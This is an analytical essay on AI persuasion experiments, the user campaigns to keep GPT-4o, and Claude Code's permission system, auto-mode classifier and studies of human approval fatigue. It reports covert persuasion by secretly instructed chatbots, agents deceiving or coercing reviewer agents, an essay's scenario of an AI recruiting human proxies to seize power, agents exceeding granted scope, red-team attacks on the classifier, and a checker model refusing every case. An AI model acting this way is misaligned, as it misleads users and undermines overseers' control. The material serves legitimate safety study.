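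Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more discreet approach. They built a chatbot with familiar features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could do this only briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with an AI that argued openly against their view.

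The researchers measured the change in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. As a rough illustration, the researchers treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote. The open conversation shifted 21 per cent of votes, and the covert campaign shifted about 1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

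The open conversation persuaded participants even though its purpose was obvious. They rated their chatbot as far more biased and far more intent on persuading them than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise basic income and did so in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the people in its group had not come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60 per cent of the group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income.

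### Can missing exposure explain the gap?

The figure of 0.034 averages over everyone whose chatbot had the secret instructions, including those who never heard an argument about basic income. If the instructions could affect only people who heard one, then the whole effect must have come from the 60 per cent who did. Dividing by their share gives the average effect on them:

0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

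This calculation assumes that the secret instructions had no effect on people who never had such a conversation, which seems reasonable because their chatbot behaved like everyone else's. It also counts every mention of basic income as exposure to the argument, and assumes that the comparison groups had no exposure.

Velez and colleagues also made a stricter, preplanned correction. They counted only conversations in which the chatbot argued the side it had been told to argue, and only people who completed the final survey. The secret instructions raised the share of these people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing by 0.51 instead of 0.60 gives an effect of about 0.068. This correction also assumes that the instructions did not make anyone less likely to hear that side.

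Either way, the corrected effect is less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. Even the top of the researchers' margin of error, 0.136, is well under half of 0.36. Missing exposure could account for the whole gap only if about 9 per cent of the group had heard the argument (0.034 ÷ 0.36), but most of them heard it.

Some of the remaining gap is probably because the covert chatbot said so little about basic income. In a typical covert conversation that raised the subject, the sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repetition did not make up for this. The third of users whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot the most openings to bring up basic income heard the argument more than twice as often as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

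Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas the covert argument might have come weeks earlier. Among the quarter of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the corrected covert effect was 0.14, about two-fifths as large as the open one. This comparison is only suggestive, because people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from others. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted.

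### How much of this happens outside experiments

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive chatbots pose to democracy. In their study, people whose chatbot had secret instructions to persuade them were slightly more likely to find it biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would presumably lose more users. But the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade, so a determined company might persuade people more effectively than they did.

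Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI persuades people better than expert humans do in studies, but finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside them, although every political campaign could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than having it. Covert persuasion is difficult to observe, so its apparent absence is by itself only weak evidence that it isn't happening. The evidence is stronger when combined with a field experiment in which the researchers knew the chatbot's exact goal and still found little effect.

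These arguments apply best to an AI that has to steer people towards a subject they had not planned to discuss. A purchasing assistant at a furniture firm does not have to do this. The manager asks it which varnish supplier to use, reads the answer because the decision is due, and may act on it within the hour. In an early trial on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. People at work choose the topic themselves, so an assistant that favours one answer probably resembles this trial more than the covert campaign.

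### People with authority, long relationships and stronger models

In the contest with debaters and the eight-week experiment, researchers averaged results over thousands of members of the public who had little at stake. They did not try to persuade the few people whose decisions would matter most to an AI seeking access. An average shift of five points could decide a close election, but it is little help in predicting whether a particular administrator will hand over a password. An AI in contact with fifty administrators might need to persuade only the most receptive one.

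There are also reasons to expect such people to be harder to persuade. They usually know their subject, can consult colleagues, and may lose their jobs if they get it wrong. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. This evidence cannot establish how often such people would give in, and neither can an experiment that offered participants a pound to give away.

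There is also little evidence about longer relationships with a chatbot. The eight-week experiment came closest to testing them, and its weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. Participants who already trusted the chatbot shifted their views somewhat more than those who did not, but the difference could be due to chance. Even twelve weeks with a research project's chatbot is short compared with years of using the same assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that with each session people felt closer to a chatbot, thought it more competent, and told it more about themselves. The study did not establish that feeling closer caused people to disclose more or made them easier to persuade.

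The experiments also provide little evidence about models much stronger than the ones they used. The contest with debaters ended in May 2026, and companies have released more capable models since. Extrapolating from the 2025 results would suggest that larger models are modestly more persuasive, but the same results showed that a change in training can matter more than a large increase in size. If the models' advantage comes from supplying more information, it may level off once people cannot read any faster. But a stronger model might get better at choosing the few facts that would persuade a particular person. Current models gain little from personalisation, though this may be as much because they do it poorly as because its potential is limited.

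### When the listener is another AI

The reviewer an agent has to convince may also be an AI. In November 2026 Smith and colleagues reported tests in which one agent asked another to approve requests that broke written rules. Averaged over three such settings, telling the first agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade raised them by 19, and telling it to coerce raised them by 6. The agents told to persuade were also told not to make anything up, but more than half of their conversations contained a false claim. Reviewing agents were much worse at resisting false statements than threats. When they turned down a request after a threat, they usually named the threat and said it did not affect their decision.

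Using a larger model as the reviewer may not help. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) showed models the answer and explanation of another model that disagreed, and found that the models often changed their answers after a single exchange. Neither a model's size nor its consistency when answering alone reliably predicted whether it would change its answer, and a small model could change the answer of a much larger one.

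## The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, some ChatGPT users got OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, a model it had just withdrawn. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for over a year, and many of these users had grown attached to it. Nobody had set out to persuade them of anything, whereas in the persuasion experiments researchers told an AI what to argue for.

On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. It wanted to spare its 700 million weekly users a confusing menu of models. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. Old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models.

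Users filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum with complaints. Some had lost a tool their work depended on, while others had lost something more like a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model would return for subscribers and that the company would decide how long to keep it based on usage. By 12 August every paying user had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the withdrawal "a miss" and was surprised by the "level of attachment", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025).

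The reprieve was partial. In September, Turley said that ChatGPT might now switch models mid-chat when the conversation turned emotional (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from its users had helped to shape the warmer styles of newer models.

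Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users who used GPT-4o at about 100,000 people. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in To Vima, said the number could be in the hundreds of thousands. The percentage understates demand because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, and only those paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o. Even they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

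The second campaign was louder than the first. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived while Altman was a guest on a live podcast, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. OpenAI still went ahead with retiring the model. Business customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, and developers will lose it on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

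### Why the first campaign worked and the second did not

In August 2025 OpenAI could easily give in to the users who wanted GPT-4o back. It was still running the model for developers, so it only had to add it back to the menu of models, and those users were paying customers.

By February OpenAI had stronger reasons to retire the model. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A victims' support group said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusion it had collected involved GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI officials had cited the difficulty of containing such harm as one reason for retiring the model. Altman had said in October that some users loved the model and that it was harming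 others.

OpenAI also gave two weeks' notice the second time, had a replacement with adjustable warmth, and could cite low usage. The two episodes differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. They do support the modest conclusion that attached users can get a company to change a decision that is easy to reverse, as these users did for about six months.

Some campaigners have since asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes the proposal, made on 7 October. OpenAI could not reverse such a release, because anyone could then run a copy indefinitely, whatever the company later learned about the model's effects.

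### What the campaigners wrote

Two studies have examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, made from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Some users had given it a name. One wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui", apparently seeing the model as a particular person and the rest of ChatGPT as only a way to reach him.

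Lai also looked at how grief turned into protest. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. The figure was 52 per cent among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", but there were only 31 of these. Mentions of lost choice had no clear link with expressions of grief. The way OpenAI removed the model may therefore have done as much to start a campaign as the removal itself. People also resist losing features of ordinary software. A current petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), opposes OpenAI's plan to retire an older ChatGPT voice mode on 11 December.

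*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two headings. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about switching to something else.

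*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of successive GPT models, interprets the campaign as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That seems only partly right. Someone who has spent a year fitting a tool into a creative business has an ordinary customer's reason to object when it disappears overnight. OpenAI gave both kinds of reason for its reversal, saying that subscribers needed time to move their work and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. Attachment was therefore not the only cause of the reversal. Hashtag posts cannot show how much it contributed, because the people who wrote them averaged about ten posts each and were presumably among the most committed users.

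### Attachment without a plan

The way OpenAI trained GPT-4o is enough to explain the campaign to keep it. Some people online have instead described the episode as an AI resisting its own shutdown through devoted followers.

The Journal reported that OpenAI showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this kind of training can go wrong. The model writes several responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds more likely. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but users in a small trial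 liked it, so OpenAI released it. Within days the company was rolling it back because the model was endorsing people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The Journal reported that the earlier version that replaced it was still sycophantic.

Training rewarded answers that people liked, and some users grew very fond of the model. When OpenAI withdrew it, they complained to the company, which wanted to keep their subscriptions. This could happen without the model knowing that it might be retired or trying to prevent it. It is an example of what Ngo described as gaining power without aiming at it.

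Lai and Wu studied public posts, so their work doesn't show what GPT-4o wrote to users in private. If a user said that its retirement was cruel, an agreeable model would presumably agree and help draft the petition, as it would for an unrelated cause. Better evidence of a plan would be a model that raised the subject unprompted with many different users and urged them to act.

The lack of a plan is only mildly reassuring. A researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* considered users' attachment a safety concern, warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a popular model might hesitate to withdraw it, whether or not the model has goals. OpenAI also made GPT-4o's successors warmer in response to the feedback, so some of its appeal outlasted it. A few users tried to preserve more of the model by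 using the API to train imitations on their own computers.

The experiments on political persuasion would have missed this kind of influence, because they measured average opinion. Suppose that GPT-4o had moved 0.1 per cent of users from complete indifference to complete devotion, a change of 100 points on a 100-point scale, and left everyone else as they were. The average would have risen by:

0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points

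None of those experiments could reliably have detected a change that small. But a company deciding whether to keep a product hears mostly from the people who care about it, and almost nobody else had a reason to object to an extra option in a submenu.

### Could an AI recruit people deliberately?

GPT-4o's admirers wanted only to keep using it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, argues that a superintelligent AI could use people like them to take over a country. The essay begins with a friend's objection that rivals have already taken the easy opportunities to gain power, as in an efficient market, and that society, unlike a computer under attack, pushes back against new tactics. The author replies that Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte all took over countries, so an AI could pick suitable people and help them do the same. The author expects a superintelligence to have faster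 methods and presents this one as the minimum it could do.

The essay argues that even if dictators work within limits set by others, they had as much power as an AI would need, since they could order the construction of whatever they thought necessary, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. They may also have been lucky. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but an AI could also wait for a crisis or help to cause one. Lenin and Hitler had both written about their plans years beforehand, which suggests that more than luck was involved. To the extent that luck does matter, the essay recommends backing many human proxies at once and putting more effort into those who make progress.

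According to the essay, an AI would probably find enough recruits. Religions have found it hard to convert adults and have grown largely through births and conquest, but an AI worshipped as a god would have the advantage of being able to answer prayers. Some people have already damaged their lives under the influence of chatbots. The AI might not need many followers. The essay suggests it would first target the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect AI to turn out well and whose products write code that runs almost everywhere.

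There is some arithmetic in favour of the portfolio. If each of 1,000 proxies had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of taking power somewhere, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

But the chances would not be independent, because proxies in the same country would compete for the same office, and exposing one would lead investigators to look for the others. The one-in-a-thousand figure is also invented, and the essay's examples can't provide a better one because they include only people who succeeded. The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail.

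A proxy who wins may also stop taking advice. Germany helped Lenin return to Russia in 1917, hoping that he would take the country out of the war. He did, and his government then encouraged revolution in Germany. The essay suggests that modern surveillance would help future dictators control their subordinates, but the AI would still have to control the dictator.

One reader objected that seeking power over others is a zero-sum contest against everyone else, including the people one hopes to control. If AI made everybody more persuasive, more people would compete and power might spread out. Another reader thought the few who own the most expensive machinery could just as easily end up with nearly all the power. Which of them is right probably depends on how evenly people share access to the best systems, and the history of dictators is little help with that.

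The GPT-4o case gives some support to the friend's point about adaptation. The reaction to the first withdrawal surprised OpenAI. Before the second, staff worked on how to announce it respectfully and the company built substitutes for what people would miss, and a much larger protest failed to stop it. After the April update, OpenAI had also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. But adapting took months, and the customers OpenAI was responding to had announced their aims publicly under a hashtag. People would have much less information to act on if an AI concealed its recruiting.

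The most practical objection is that attached users seldom have much authority. One of the essay's readers imagined a likeable but not very intelligent AI bringing together five capable people who trusted one another because they all trusted it. The reader said that people who declare their love for a chatbot are mostly older, about four-fifths of them women, and rarely the engineers or security experts such a group would need. This is one person's impression, and people may hide an attachment that would embarrass them at work. About 200 people held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models in August 2025 in San Francisco, where much of the industry is based.

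At least some people inside OpenAI were hostile to GPT-4o. Wu records that a member of the company's technical staff publicly called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it would die soon. The campaigners could only petition OpenAI from outside, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if the person in charge of the servers could not bear to switch a model off.

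## What software developers let Claude Code do

Software developers give AI agents access to computer systems every day, whereas the people who campaigned for GPT-4o had no such access to give. A coding agent works on the developer's computer, often with the developer's logins to company servers, and can do most of what the developer can do there. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes a request in ordinary language, such as a request to fix a bug. It reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or needs an answer. Anthropic has published figures on how closely developers supervise this work, and an experiment on how well they supervise it.

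### From asking every time to never asking

The permission system is ordinary software that stands between the model and the computer. The model proposes an action, and Claude Code runs it, blocks it or prompts the user for approval. Anthropic's documentation notes that instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

In Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or approve it and ask not to see that kind of prompt again. Users can also write rules in a settings file that allow certain actions without a prompt. A rule can be as narrow as one test command, but a rule that allows any command starting with "python" permits almost anything, because Python is a general programming language and a script can delete files or send them elsewhere.

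Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several other settings. In plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. In another mode, the agent can edit files in the project folder without asking, but must still ask before running most other commands. A mode named bypassPermissions skips nearly all prompts and safety checks. Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments, such as a virtual machine without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the user's own system. Even in this mode, Claude Code normally stops a command that it recognises as deleting something like the user's entire home folder. A setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously" now lets users switch off that check as well.

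### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, which Anthropic released as a research preview in March 2026, a second AI model, called an action classifier, allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, though it sets aside very broad ones, such as a rule allowing all Python commands. It then allows the agent to read files and edit files in the project folder, where developers can usually see and undo changes. The classifier checks nearly everything else, including most commands and anything that sends data over the network.

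Claude Code's auto mode checks actions in two stages, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. The first stage quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, the second stage reasons through the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent.

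The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. This seems wise, given how often the reviewing agents in Smith and colleagues' tests accepted false claims. But it also means that if the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

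By default the classifier blocks actions that destroy data, send private material outside, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only with specific instructions. For example, permission to "force-push", which means overwriting a project's shared history, has no effect unless the user names the branch, or version of the project, to overwrite. Users can also tell the agent to observe limits, such as not publishing anything before they have reviewed it. Such a limit can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic advises writing a rule if the limit has to hold.

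When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full control of the company's cloud account. The classifier blocked the command, but a busy person might well have approved it, since it would have provided the billing access they wanted.

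### What the usage figures show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used millions of interactions to examine how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

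Anthropic interprets this as users changing strategy with experience. New users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that users can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

The figures fit this interpretation, but they don't establish that experienced users supervise as well as new ones. Someone who has turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may be objections that a new user would have made by refusing a prompt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more guidance, as Anthropic acknowledges. The most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases people were supplying technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was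 slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

According to August figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval.

Many users had also set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the terminal version had written a standing allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed every such command and another 43 per cent had rules for languages such as Python that allow nearly as much. It doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the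 checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these presumably ran in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but the figure does not separate them from sessions on everyday laptops.

### Does approving 97 per cent of prompts show carelessness?

Most requests are probably safe, so a careful person would also approve most of them. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, though that figure comes from other companies' software using Anthropic's models and is only a rough guide to Claude Code. The classifier allowed 99.6 per cent of the 10,000 ordinary actions in Anthropic's test, which is not evidence that it misses dangerous ones. The important figure is how many of the dangerous requests people refuse, which cannot be worked out from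 an overall approval rate.

The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it looks. Users normally revise a plan by rejecting it. They choose "No, keep planning" from Claude Code's menu and can then explain what to change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that people made around 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Developers who mostly leave the commands to the agent could reject two plans in five because they wanted a different design, and still miss a command that would wipe a disk.

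*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, provides more direct evidence of inattention. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely, possibly because the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and have more prompts to answer. The developers reported their own behaviour, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample.

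In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues studied people who review code that AI agents submit to open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in reviewers' early reviews to 36.8 per cent in their later ones. Reviewers also put less effort into their comments, although the submissions had not become smaller. Over the same period, approval of code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain this better than justified trust alone. Still, even in their later reviews, reviewers approved little more than a third of what agents submitted, so people can remain quite strict about an agent's finished work.

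*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating a user's repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that they want the same decision made automatically in future. It suggests that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than from preference.

Even a conscientious user may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval for all actions, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information for the user. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and the user would have to read and understand the script to know what that is.

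### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out what people do when a permission prompt is dangerous, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them, but not on what. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

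The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier caught 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught 137 commands (143 − 6) and neither caught 110 (1,053 − 937 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
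|---|---|---|---|
| Person rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone and 13.6 per cent for a person alone.

People added little protection against the commands that the classifier missed. They caught only 5.2 per cent of these (6 of 116), compared with 14.6 per cent of the commands that it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed apparently looked harmless to people too.

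This result applies to people who answer prompts as these testers did. It does not measure what a developer could add by investigating a few unusual commands or by setting limits before the agent starts.

### How much of the failure was fatigue?

The testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not fall. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

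But fatigue within a session cannot be the main explanation, because testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands near the start. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work. Others may not have recognised the danger or may not have cared about a practice project. Showing fewer prompts would address only part of the problem.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may not be entirely due to fatigue either. People who approve every prompt without reading it get through prompts faster, so they could make up more of the group that had seen 50. Choosing at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, regardless of how fast they worked, would help to rule this out, but Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the timing was decided.

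The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous prompts, whereas Claude Code's users reject about 3 per cent of all prompts, most of them presumably harmless. This is one sign that the testers were not clicking entirely at random. After 50 prompts, however, they rejected only 5 per cent, which is not far above the users' rate. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people in different settings.

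### Testing Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, commissioned the experiment and published it when announcing a change that the results supported. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the sample size is not a problem. It is less clear how well the result describes developers at work.

The testers were using an environment set up for the study, not their own projects. They would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted, whereas a developer could lose a week's work and perhaps a job. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Even if developers in their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier.

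The experiment also tested the classifier only on dangerous commands, so a useless classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The case for the classifier therefore depends on the low rate of mistaken blocks in Anthropic's earlier test. But that test used Anthropic employees' work, and an outside team later found many more mistaken blocks.

The swapped commands were also "clearly dangerous", and probably easier to spot than the mistakes agents make when trying too hard to help. In the earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic wrote then that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone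 who carefully approves every action by hand.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It covers only sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

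These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each mode. Suppose that each mode had 10,000 sessions, and that 6 in each did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be:

6 ÷ 95 ≈ 6.3 per cent

6 ÷ 250 = 2.4 per cent

The two modes would be equally safe, and the published percentages would be the same. These counts are invented. Anthropic may have had good reason to think its system flagged both kinds of session alike, but its announcement gives no rate for all sessions. Users also chose their own mode at the time, so the people and tasks in the two groups may have differed.

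Outside firms tested auto mode too. Apollo Research, which specialises in AI safety, ran simulated attacks and reported the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier against them. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, but this figure includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded. But even with checks bypassed, such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time. The models resisted nearly all attacks on their own, so this test could show little about what auto mode adds.

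### When nobody has stated the limits

The strongest independent challenge to the 89 per cent figure came in November, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Claude Code and two competitors routine maintenance jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files. Each job had fixed limits on what the agent was entitled to change, but the request often left some of them out. In one example, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approves.

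Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted limits and blocked 19 of 52 permitted actions. It therefore blocked 46 per cent of the forbidden actions and 37 per cent of the permitted ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved larger shares of the forbidden actions, 93 and 80 per cent respectively. Claude Code's classifier was also inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, it approved 10 in one repeat and 16 in another.

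These results do not contradict Anthropic's experiment. Deleting old files can look like what the user wanted, whereas wiping a disk looks dangerous whatever the request. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so no checker, however capable, could have applied them. The users might have known the rules, but only if they noticed from the prompt that the files belonged to someone else.

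Replacing the checkers with stronger models from the same companies did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, Claude Code approved only 1 of the 24 forbidden actions, but Opus refused to judge every case that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of a separate set of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

Stating the limits beforehand improved the checking far more than the testers' approvals could have done in Anthropic's experiment. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request saying, for example, whose files the agent could delete and in which part of the system. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's classifier then approved 8 per cent of the forbidden ones, down from 67 per cent, and blocked 2 per cent of the permitted ones, down from 42 per cent. This is close to a best case, because the added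 sentences contained the rules that defined the right answers, and real users will forget some of their own limits.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode only to customers on the Team plan, who had to turn it on (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, starting on 14 August. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and people using Claude Code through other cloud providers, still had to opt in.

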